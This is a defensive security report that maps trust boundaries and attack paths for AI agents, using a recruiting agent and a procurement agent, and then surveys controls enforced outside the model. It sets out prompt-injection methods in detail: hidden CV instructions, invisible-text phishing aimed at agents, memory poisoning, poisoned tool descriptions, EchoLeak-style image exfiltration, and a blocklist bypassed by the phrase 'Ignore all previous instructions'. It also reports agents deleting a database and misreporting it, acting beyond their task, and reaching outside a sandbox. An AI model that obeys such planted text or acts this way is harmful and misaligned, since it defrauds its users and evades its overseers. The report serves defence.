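# Defence in depth for AI agents: choosing security controls across trust boundaries

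## Agents, trust boundaries and the idea of layered defence

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several controls, arranged so that the failure of any one does not expose the whole system. A control is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or reverses harm, such as a password check, a spending limit, an alarm or a backup. The idea is much older than AI, and this report applies it to AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools, with little or no human action between steps. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as sending email or querying a database. With an email tool, an agent can send a message itself instead of drafting it for a person to send, as a chatbot does.

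In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals building tools to plant hostile instructions in the material that agents read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and protecting them with established methods, including defence in depth.

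### One task, from request to result

Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to read the day's job applications and invite the best candidate to an interview. The agent can open the applications mailbox, search the candidate database, check the calendar, and send email in the recruiter's name.

Software around the model first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. According to *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), the prompt contains the developer's system instructions, which set the agent's purpose and limits, then the user's request, then material from the agent's memory or outside sources. The model generates a plan from this text, starting with a call to the mailbox tool. The surrounding software runs the call with credentials the company has issued and adds the result, several CVs, to the prompt. The model generates another step from the longer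 prompt, and the loop repeats until the agent has compared the candidates, found a free hour and sent the invitation. The agent then reports back to the recruiter and may save a note for next time.

The task has crossed several trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data, instructions or authority pass between parties or components that the system's owner trusts to different degrees. Strangers wrote the CVs, so one boundary is where their text enters the prompt. Another is where the model's output becomes an email carrying the recruiter's authority. The saved note is a third boundary and is easier to overlook. Díaz and colleagues point out that an agent may store a malicious instruction as a "fact" summarised from a document, and that the stored text can influence later, unrelated tasks. The final display is also a boundary, because a web address in the agent's answer can carry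 private data to an outsider's server when the recruiter's browser fetches an image from it.

The crossing that deserves the most protection depends on the threat model, which is a description of what the owner wants to protect, who may attack, where attackers start and what they can do. For the recruiter's agent, one plausible attacker is an applicant who has no account on the system and can only submit a CV. Another is a dishonest employee who can type requests to the agent directly. Strong login checks help against an outsider who tries to pose as an employee, but not against an applicant who attacks through a CV.

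### Instructions and data in one stream

The applicant's best method of attack is prompt injection, which is text that causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. Until early 2023, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect case in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that instructions on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. The attacker needed no access to the victim's session. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives an example close to the recruiter's, in which a candidate hides a line in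 a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

Engineers have long dealt with systems that confuse commands with data, and they have usually found a fix. The old telephone network carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into, say, a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

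A language model processes its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. David C argues that nothing in this process distinguishes commands from data, so prompt injection may never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the prompt in role tags, which label it as system instruction, user message or tool output, and by training models to treat tool output as information that carries no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels determine how models represent text internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the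 classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output and found that the models still represented them as user text, because they sounded like a user. Across four models, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%.

Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate was 2% where the planted command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. Only the framing around the command varied, so coincidence is unlikely.

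The probing covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it does not establish how far the largest current models share the weakness. Training also helps somewhat. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, plain injections succeeded no more than 2% of the time against most models. The researchers attribute this resistance to the models having memorised known attack patterns, and new wording can get past a memorised pattern. Agent designers should expect some injections to work and decide in advance what happens when they do.

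### Checks, privileges and deputies

Computer security faced a similar problem half a century ago, when organisations began to share one machine among people they did not trust equally. The usual defence had been to put a barrier around the computer and require a security clearance for everybody inside it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force, considered instead the threat from a malicious user with legitimate access. The panel proposed the concept of a reference monitor, in which the system checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

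Anderson's panel found that a commercial operating system of the day failed those requirements. The hardware's memory checks lapsed whenever the supervisor program acted on a user's behalf, and the supervisor and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A language model would do worse as a reference monitor, since outside text can change its behaviour and nobody can test it completely. The check on an agent's actions therefore belongs at least partly in ordinary software outside the model. Even a perfect check can establish only that the recruiter's agent may send email. It cannot determine whether the recruiter or a CV prompted a particular message.

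Three years after Anderson's study, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that are still standard teaching. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) shows students the original page. The best-known principle, least privilege, requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges the job needs. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Complete mediation is close to Anderson's second requirement, that every access be checked. Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, held by different people or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it.

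Under least privilege, the recruiter's agent would be able to read only one mail folder and send only one kind of message. Díaz and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions should also change with the task, because a general-purpose agent needs many permissions over a week but only a few at a time.

Least privilege limits what a program can do, but a program may still use a legitimate privilege for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost. Hardy explained that the compiler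 worked for two parties, drew authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities apart.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would supply a capability for the output file with the request, and someone without a capability for the billing records could not make the compiler write to them. This remedy only partly protects an agent. If the model holds capabilities for both the candidate database and the outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still influence which ones it uses and for what. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that its designers can reduce the risk and the damage but cannot remove the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of a company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance systems,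 email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

### Two aims of defence in depth

If no single control is certain to hold, the obvious response is to add more. Their effect depends on where they are placed. Defence in depth also has two aims that are easy to confuse.

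One kind of layered defence is depth along a path, which means placing several controls on the same attack path. An attack path is a sequence of boundary crossings that takes an attacker from a starting point to a harmful outcome, for example from a submitted CV to an email that leaks the candidate database. The owner might screen incoming CVs for suspicious text, block messages to unfamiliar addresses, and ask the recruiter to approve anything with an attachment. The attack then has to get past all three controls.

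The usual model of layered defence comes from the study of accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes continually open, shut and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason traced the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes and violations by people working directly with the system, like the Chernobyl operators who switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are older weaknesses that designers and managers built in, such as an unreliable alarm or an unworkable procedure, and they may lie dormant for years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) recounts how the model developed over about a decade and the criticism it drew. The model needs amending for security because attackers, unlike accidents, involve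 a deliberate search for places where the holes line up. Extra layers also help little if one weakness opens a hole in all of them, so the value of depth depends on how independently the layers fail.

The other aim is to separate compartments so that a breach in one doesn't spread to the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines the extreme case, complete isolation, in which neither information nor control can flow from one compartment to another. Most working systems have only partial separation. For example, the recruiter's agent might have no route to payroll, and might handle each CV in a fresh session so that no session contains text from two applicants.

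A second hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows what can happen without such walls. An attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent. The system checked the agent's permissions only at start-up, so the attacker can use them to reach account-management functions. Little separates this agent from the others, so the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. Another check on the scheduling component might have made the original breach less likely, but it would not have limited the attacker's movement from support to refunds once the breach had happened.

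Neither aim substitutes for the other, because a fourth control on the path from CV to email does not reduce what an attacker can reach after getting past all four, and isolating payroll does not make the email path harder to exploit. Google likewise recommends independently resilient layers and compartments along clear boundaries as separate approaches in its handbook on secure and reliable systems. The handbook also has a section headed "Controlling the Blast Radius", which covers separation by role, location and time.

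### What is different about agents

Hardy's attacker could choose only a file name, because the compiler's own code fixed what it would do with that file and in what order. An instruction injected into a CV, however, can influence which tool the agent calls, what it passes to that tool and what it does next. In a conventional application, the code that parses a stranger's upload is usually separate from the code that sends mail or approves payments, so a designer can put a check between them. In an agent, one component reads the hostile text, can use the credentials and chooses the actions. If that component fails, the attack may cross the boundaries into the prompt, out to the mail system and into memory within a single task. The agent's loop increases the risk because, as Díaz and colleagues note, each planning cycle is another opportunity for malicious data to take over.

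David C's rule for estimating the damage is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should drop to a party's privileges when it processes that party's information. This design rule is simple and would stop the CV attack. Taken literally, it would also stop the recruiter's agent from sending an invitation after reading the applications, because no applicant has the right to send mail in the recruiter's name.

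## Mapping the boundaries and the attack paths

Whether a rule like that is worth its price depends on the particular agent, so the designer first needs a map of it. Drawing one takes five steps:

1. List the assets and the severe outcomes, meaning the few results the owner most needs to prevent.
2. Draw how data moves and, separately, whose authority each action uses.
3. Mark every trust boundary on the drawing.
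4. List the places where an attacker could start.
5. Trace every path from a starting point to a severe outcome.

Authority needs its own diagram because every component may permit an action that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to avoid holding up invoices. The company may well permit payments of that size to that vendor, but renewing means signing a contract, and the agent's task was to process invoices.

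The last step yields only candidate attack paths. *AgentXploit* (2026), which presents a system for attacking agents before their owners deploy them, points out that reading an agent's code can suggest an attack path but cannot by itself establish that the path works. A first map should therefore err towards including too many paths.

### A procurement agent

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the company gives an agent broad access well before the attack, to reduce friction, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions without checking them. A slightly weaker version of this agent is a good example to map.

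Suppose a company's buyers use an agent that reads email from suppliers, searches the contract archive and keeps notes from one session to the next. It books deliveries through a third-party scheduling tool and consults another agent that checks invoices. It can also send email from the purchasing department's address and propose payments, each naming a supplier, an amount and a bank account. Unlike the agent in the guidance, it cannot alter contracts or approve payments.

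The map should first show the system with no security controls except buyer login. In this version, the payment system pays any well-formed proposal and the mail system delivers to any address. A designer who draws the existing controls first tends to leave out the paths those controls are supposed to block, which are the paths that matter if a control fails.

The two severe outcomes are money going to an attacker's account and confidential contract terms reaching an outsider. A wrongly booked delivery is a nuisance. OpenAI suggests three measures for judging how exposed such a deployment is. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible once the controls are working. The maximum completed effect is the worst thing the agent can finish before another person or system makes an independent decision. For the bare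 procurement agent, that is a payment of any size the account can cover. Requiring a human to approve payments would reduce this to a proposed payment, but the agent could still read the contracts and disclose them by another route.

### Seven boundaries

When a buyer types a request, instructions cross from user to agent, and the agent is supposed to act within the buyer's authority. The login establishes who is asking, but not whether that person is entitled to what the agent can deliver. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

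Outside content crosses into the model whenever the agent opens an email, an attachment or a web page. The contract archive belongs on this boundary too, because suppliers wrote many of the contracts, and any hostile text in them is still dangerous when stored on a company server.

The model sends a tool's name and some values, such as an account number, across the boundary to its tools, where they become an action under real credentials. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding whether the agent may use the payment tool at all and deciding whether it may make a particular payment to a particular account. The results return across the same boundary.

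An agent's notes carry material from one session to the next, and often from one person to another. Schneider's conference slides, *Every Component Passed Review*, describe a summary that one user's session writes on Tuesday and another user's session reads on Friday, by which time it looks like the agent's own knowledge. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that, for this reason, any mark showing that text came from an untrusted source must persist across sessions.

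The procurement agent and the invoice-checking agent exchange requests and verdicts. Schneider's rule is to trust another agent no more than the least trustworthy input it reads, and the invoice checker reads invoices that attackers may have written. In his example of a customer service system with four agents, the triage agent, which talks to the public, passes a ticket containing hidden instructions towards the transaction agent, which can change accounts. The supervising agent logs the result as legitimate because every message followed the agreed protocol.

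A third-party component brings in code, updates and results, along with a description that the model reads when deciding which tool to call. In one of Schneider's examples, a tool that supposedly checks software for outdated parts has a description instructing the model to read the project's secret configuration files and pass their contents to the tool. The description also states that an audit standard requires this and that the user doesn't need to be told. A supplier can also submit a harmless description for approval and change it a week later.

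The last boundary lies between the organisation and the outside world. Emails and payments obviously cross it, but so do requests that people may not think of as sending data, such as a browser fetching an image to display in the agent's answer.

### Where attackers start

The easiest place for an attacker to start is the mailbox, since anyone can write to it. An attacker who has taken over a genuine supplier's account also starts there, but is much harder to spot because the address and the earlier correspondence are real. Other attackers start with more access: a dishonest buyer, an intruder at the company that makes the scheduling tool, or someone who already controls the invoice-checking agent. Somebody may also have tampered with the model before the company installed it.

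For each of these, the map should record what the attacker can change and observe. *Trident* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, assumes an adaptive attacker, one who knows the design and changes the injected text to suit it. This attacker can also see any email the agent sends to an address they control. An attacker who doesn't know the defences at first can still learn them and adapt, and anyone who can send the procurement agent a hundred emails and watch the replies is well placed to do so.

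Assumptions about where an attack can start determine which paths appear on the map. *ATrust* (2026) describes another defence, which cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent from about 50% to under 4%. The tests assume that users, tools and outside service providers are all benign, so they don't show whether the defence would work against a compromised scheduling tool. *Trident* treats all content sources and language models as untrusted, but it trusts the user and assumes that attackers cannot modify the tools. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) distrusts third-party tools but describes the agent itself as "honest but vulnerable", which excludes a model that misbehaves of its own accord. These limits are reasonable for a research paper, but they still apply when a company adopts one of the defences.

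### Four paths to harm

Path A runs from a hostile email to a fraudulent payment. The attacker writes as a known supplier and gives a new bank account for an unpaid invoice. A buyer asks the agent to process the morning's invoices. The agent reads the email, asks the invoice-checking agent whether the amount matches the order, and is told that it does. It then proposes a payment to the attacker's account, and the payment system makes it. The email doesn't need to contain an instruction. A lie about a change of bank would be enough, as it is with human clerks, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch it.

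Criminals have already tried the first step of this attack path. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and contained invoices for around $88,000, invented reply chains and a discount about to expire. Each also contained a message for email-reading agents, which the attackers encoded in invisible characters and set in white text one pixel high. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another security company, has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

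Models vary widely in how often they act on planted text. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task. Cheaper models, the kind companies use for high-volume work, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and flagship models 19%. In a separate simulation of a payment assistant, two of the cheaper models attempted the fraudulent payout in all ten trials. These attempts took place in a sandbox with no real money, but a company that runs thousands of invoices through an inexpensive model should expect the model to leave path A open.

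Path B runs from a hostile email to leaked contracts. The attacker, posing as a supplier's accountant, asks for the agreed prices "for reconciliation" and includes text that steers the agent towards other suppliers' contracts. The agent searches the archive and replies with what it finds. Even a perfect payment control would not stop this attack, because it never uses the payment tool. Schneider cites Simon Willison's test for spotting such paths, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The procurement agent has all three in a single session.

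It may also have exits that the designer did not draw. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs had demonstrated, became public in June 2025. By Schneider's account, an email containing invisible text sat in the inbox until the user asked for a summary of recent messages, and Copilot retrieved it along with the others. The hidden text contained instructions to build an image address that included the most sensitive content Copilot could find. The browser then sent that content to the attacker by loading the image, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, but blocking the procurement agent's outgoing email would leave this kind of exit open.

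Path C runs from a compromised third-party tool to a payment. An intruder at the scheduling company changes what its tool returns, adding to a routine delivery confirmation an instruction for the agent to release the supplier's payment to a different account. A scanner for incoming mail would miss this because the instruction doesn't arrive by email. The attack is worse if the scheduling tool runs with the agent's own credentials, because the intruder can then call the payment system directly, without needing the model to follow an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario is close to this second version.

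Path D runs from a hostile email, through a stored note, to a payment in a later session. The first session looks harmless because the agent only summarises the email and saves a note that the supplier has changed banks. Three weeks later, a different buyer asks it to settle that supplier's account. The agent finds the new bank details in its notes and proposes the payment. A rule that blocks payments in any session that has read outside email would stop path A but not path D, because the later session has read only the note.

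Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, reports an attack of this kind on the memory of Google's Gemini, in which planted text influenced answers weeks later. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that one person may plant such material and another may trigger it later. Deleting the original email doesn't remove the planted text from memory. An investigator who looks only at the session in which the money was transferred would see a buyer's ordinary request and an agent following its notes.

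The table shows where the four paths cross the seven boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | Requests and the user's authority | None; a dishonest buyer would start here |
| Outside content to model | Emails, attachments, web pages, suppliers' contracts | A, B, D |
| Model to tools | Tool names and values, then results | A, B, D; C unless the tool already holds credentials |
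| One session to the next | Notes and summaries | D |
| Agent to agent | Requests and verdicts | A, C and D, if the agent asks for an invoice check |
| Third-party component to agent | Code, updates, descriptions, results | C |
| Organisation to outside world | Payments, emails, web requests | A, B, C, D |

A path usually has several variants, which Schneider records in an attack tree. The harmful outcome goes at the top. The conditions the attacker must meet go below it, joined by "and", and the alternative ways of meeting each condition go below that condition, joined by "or". For path D, the agent must read the hostile text, save it and use the note later, and the payment must go through. The hostile text could arrive in the body of an email, in an attachment or in a contract. Blocking any one of the four conditions breaks the path, but blocking only email bodies would still let the text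 arrive by the other two routes.

### A model that works for the attacker

All four paths could end with the model being fooled. The map should also cover the broader case in which the model may propose any action, with any values, at any time, and tell the user anything about it.

One reason is that a successful injection already creates this situation while it lasts. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a model with a backdoor hidden in its weights and a clean model under injection both produce the same thing at the tool boundary, a proposed call to pay the wrong account. Detecting such backdoors remains an open research problem, but the call itself can be checked without knowing what caused it.

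Hidden conditions can also lie outside the model's weights. Matsuoka describes a compromised system as one that follows a malicious policy when a trigger condition is met and a benign policy otherwise. The trigger can depend on the current conversation, the environment (including retrieved documents), the stored memory or the state of the software around the model, so testing the model alone in a chat window is not enough to certify the agent. Matsuoka found no public case up to August 2026 in which an attack had progressed from a dormant condition to coordinated destruction, though experiments and separate incidents have demonstrated the individual parts.

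Models also go wrong without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the mild example of an agent that is asked to email Mike about a project and picks the wrong Mike. Sotiropoulos cites a coding agent at Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Three kinds of cause therefore lead to the same worst case, which the designer needs to analyse only once.

Assuming the model is hostile is a way of reading the map, not a prediction about its behaviour, so the assumption is useful even for a reputable model that behaves well nearly all the time. The designer asks which severe outcomes remain reachable under this assumption. For the bare procurement agent, both do. Any safeguard that needs the model's cooperation must be discounted, including a system prompt instruction to double-check new bank details or a rule that lets the agent decide when to consult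 a human. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accordingly want designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval. This still leaves a gap, because the model may write the explanation that the approver reads.

### Three published maps

Most teams can start from an existing list of risks. The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from excessive access and stolen identities. Design and configuration risks include permissions that the system checks only at start-up. Behaviour risks cover an agent that pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or follows an attacker's instructions. Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and data, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component caused an outcome.

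The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend defence in depth, with controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including user inputs, tool calls, data preparation and the running of the model itself. They also advise separating agents by function and controlling the handoffs between them. This advice is sound, but the guidance's five risk categories describe kinds of weakness without locating them in the system. The procurement and customer-support scenarios both begin with a compromised component and end with someone manipulating money, yet the guidance uses one to illustrate privilege risks and the other to illustrate design risks. None of its five scenarios includes an attack that passes through stored notes, so a team working from them could easily miss path D.

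In Google's 2025 paper, Díaz and colleagues follow a request through an agent's components: input, system instructions, planning, tools, memory and the rendering of the answer. They attach security questions to these stages and name two main risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, which match the procurement agent's two severe outcomes. Their remedy combines fixed rules outside the model with defences that rely on models' judgement. Going component by component makes path D and the image exit on path B easy to find, because the paper's diagram includes memory and rendering. However, the diagram shows one agent inside one application, and the text warns only briefly about other agents and outside suppliers, so path C and the invoice checker are easier to overlook.

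OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect most of its ten risks to real incidents. Applied to the procurement agent, they look like this:

| OWASP risk | How it could appear in the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in a supplier's email redirects the task |
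| Tool misuse | The agent leaks contracts using only the search and email it may use |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The scheduling tool acts with the agent's credentials |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the scheduling tool contains hostile instructions |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs an attacker's script, if someone later gives it a tool for running code |
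| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about bank details survives into later sessions |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges the invoice checker's verdict |
| Cascading failures | Other agents act on a false supplier record |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades an approver |
| Rogue agents | The model pursues aims that nobody gave it |

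The list helps catch omissions, such as forged verdicts and persuaded approvers, which the four paths leave out. But one attack can fall into several categories. In Sotiropoulos's own example of trust exploitation, a finance operator approves a fraudulent payment because a poisoned memory entry causes an assistant to report that it has verified the policy requirements. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) finds attacks through software packages in all ten categories, none of which is a natural fit. A team could assign a control to every category and still have none at a useful point on path D. Schneider calls the list, used without a drawing, "a checklist with no map". He traces the paths first, then consults OWASP for names and remedies.

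### Common mapping errors

The most common mistake is to draw the agent as a single trusted box with only the mailbox outside it. This shows one boundary where the procurement agent has seven, and makes notes, tool results and the invoice checker's verdicts all appear to come from a trusted source. AWS's *Design principles*, Amazon's guidance for builders of agents, states, "The agent itself is not a trust boundary." It also treats users' input, memory, tool traffic and messages between agents as untrusted. Mellafe Zuvic divides the box, placing the model outside the trusted area and the surrounding software and tools inside it. This is a great improvement for paths A, B and D, but for path C the procurement team would need another line between the company's own tools and the scheduling tool.

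Another error is to mark a tool as "permitted" and stop there. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three could limit which tools an agent sees, but by default none checked the values in each call against a fixed policy before running it, so a correctly formatted account number could pass regardless of who owned the account. Developers can add this check themselves, but a team that sees "access control" on a toolkit's feature list may assume the check is built in and mark it on their map.

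Reviewing components one at a time can miss attacks that depend on how they work together. In Schneider's reading of EchoLeak, the email handling, retrieval, model call and connectors would each have passed a security review, but the attack worked by chaining them together. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of abilities, since reading sensitive data and sending messages may each be acceptable until one agent can do both.

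Finally, maps go out of date when tools change. The scheduling tool might only read the calendar today, but its next update could let it change supplier records, even if nobody at the company touches the agent. OpenAI advises keeping such new abilities switched off until their owner has reviewed them. For the procurement agent, that review should include tracing the attack paths again, because a tool that can edit supplier records gives an attacker a way to change bank details without sending an email.

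## Controls enforced outside the model

If the model could propose any action, the first controls to choose are those that don't depend on its cooperation. These are ordinary engineering, such as a program that checks payments, a credential that expires or a network with no route to the outside. They work the same way whether the model is functioning properly, has been tricked or is hostile. But each control protects only certain boundaries, and people have to write it, configure it and keep it up to date.

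### A policy engine judges one purchase

A policy engine is ordinary software that sits at the boundary between the model and its tools and uses fixed rules to allow, block or escalate each action the model proposes. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a spending rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm any between $100 and $500.

Suppose an agent under this rule tries to buy a $340 office chair. The model produces a call naming the purchase tool, the item, the seller and the price. The surrounding software holds the call and passes it to the policy engine, which applies the spending rule because the tool spends money. The engine reads the price from the call, places it in the middle band and prompts the user to confirm. If the user agrees, the software runs the same call that the engine checked. The engine would have allowed a $60 purchase without confirmation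 and refused a $620 purchase regardless of any justification in the model's output.

The engine can also take earlier steps into account. Another of Google's sample rules stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after processing data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. The spending rule must also track earlier purchases, because an agent could otherwise make six purchases of $99 without anyone noticing.

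Google's thresholds would not suit the procurement agent, which may handle invoices for tens of thousands of dollars. A better rule would compare the bank account in each proposed payment with the one in the company's own supplier record, and refuse the payment if they differ. This would stop paths A and D, and the version of path C in which the scheduling tool tricks the model, because the rule applies however the false account number arrived. It would not stop path B, which involves no payment, or a real supplier who overcharges.

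Rules are also easy to get wrong. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) includes sample code for a customer-service agent that issues refunds. In its example attack, a customer with a $149 order demands $10,000. One rule blocks prompts that contain certain phrases, including "ignore previous instructions". The attack begins "Ignore all previous instructions", which doesn't match any phrase on the list, so the rule lets it through. Another rule refuses to update an order unless the text of the database command contains "149.00". A refund of $9,149.00 would pass because it contains those characters, while a legitimate refund of $80 would be blocked. The code is a demonstration, and Saboo and Dong recommend automated tests for such rules. Still, these are ordinary mistakes, and a production rule should compare the refund with the order record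 as numbers.

Even a correct rule can give the wrong result in a case that its writers didn't foresee. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted or may be theft, and the two are hard to distinguish with a simple fixed rule. Writing rules for every combination of tools also becomes harder as an agent gains more of them.

### Why Google pairs rules with models

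Google therefore combines policy engines with defences that use a model's judgement. It trains the agent's model on examples of attacks so that the model learns to ignore planted instructions. Smaller "guard models" check inputs and outputs for signs of attack. A model can also estimate whether the agent's plan will lead to a bad outcome.

Díaz and colleagues argue that neither fixed rules nor model-based defences are enough alone. Fixed rules are predictable, and engineers can test and audit them, but they lack context and can make a versatile agent much less useful. Models can detect attacks that no rule covers, but new attacks can evade them and their failures are hard to predict.

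Rules limit the worst outcome, while models reduce how often something goes wrong within those limits. On path B, a model might detect that a supplier asking about its own prices seems unusually interested in other suppliers' prices, but the owner shouldn't depend on this. OpenAI similarly advises that a review model may recommend escalation but should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

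### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

A policy engine can check only the calls that reach it. A component that holds a password with broad access may be able to bypass the engine, so the designer also has to limit what each component can do with its own credentials. These limits protect the agent's boundaries with its tools, other agents and third-party components.

In OpenAI's design, an agent has its own identity, separate from any employee's. When a buyer starts a task, the system creates a token tied to that buyer, the running agent and the purpose of the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one kind of action on one resource. A separate service stores any long-lived secrets and keeps them out of the prompt, where an injection could lead the model to reveal them.

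With this arrangement, the procurement agent would have no payment credential while booking deliveries. The scheduling tool would have its own identity, with access only to the calendar. That would close the worse version of path C, in which the tool shares the agent's credentials.

Saboo and Dong have each agent sign every database change with its own key, which stays inside tamper-resistant hardware. The database verifies the signature before it accepts the change. If someone later edits a $149 refund to read $10,000, the signature no longer matches and an audit will find the altered row. However, if an attacker persuades the agent to request $10,000, the agent will sign that request and the signature will be valid. Credentials have the same limitation, since on path A the legitimate agent uses the correct credential to pay the wrong account.

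Controls enforced outside the model most often fail because access remains after it is needed. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave a token valid at another service, while revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way, so an emergency procedure has to do both. Access can also accumulate through OAuth, a standard that lets a person connect one application to another without sharing a password. An employee who connects a new calendar app to the purchasing mailbox may create access that nobody has recorded. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends that only an administrator be able to consent to such connections, and that organisations review them at least every six months and log their use centrally.

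### Sandboxes and limits on outbound traffic

A sandbox restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Saboo and Dong run code written by their agent in a sandbox with no network connection, 64 megabytes of memory and a five-second time limit. Injected code therefore has no network connection over which to send the company's keys to an attacker. They also add gVisor, software that sits between the code and the host machine's operating system, because ordinary containers share the host's kernel and a flaw in it could expose the whole machine.

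The procurement agent doesn't run code, but its owner can still limit what its server can connect to. The server needs to reach the mail system, the contract archive, the payment system, the invoice checker and the scheduling service. If it can reach nothing else, a hijacked agent can't upload contracts to an attacker's website. OpenAI notes that an agent with a command shell and unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls.

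This guards the boundary between the organisation and the outside world, but data can still leave through path B in two ways. The agent has to be able to send email, and the EchoLeak image trick still works because the buyer's browser is outside any sandbox around the agent. Stopping the image trick requires a separate control in the application that displays the agent's answers, which must remove images from unapproved addresses.

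Sandboxes fail through flaws in their code and connections left open, and capable models may be good at finding both. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a test of maximum cyber capability in which OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, accessed Hugging Face, an outside platform for AI researchers.

### Pinned components

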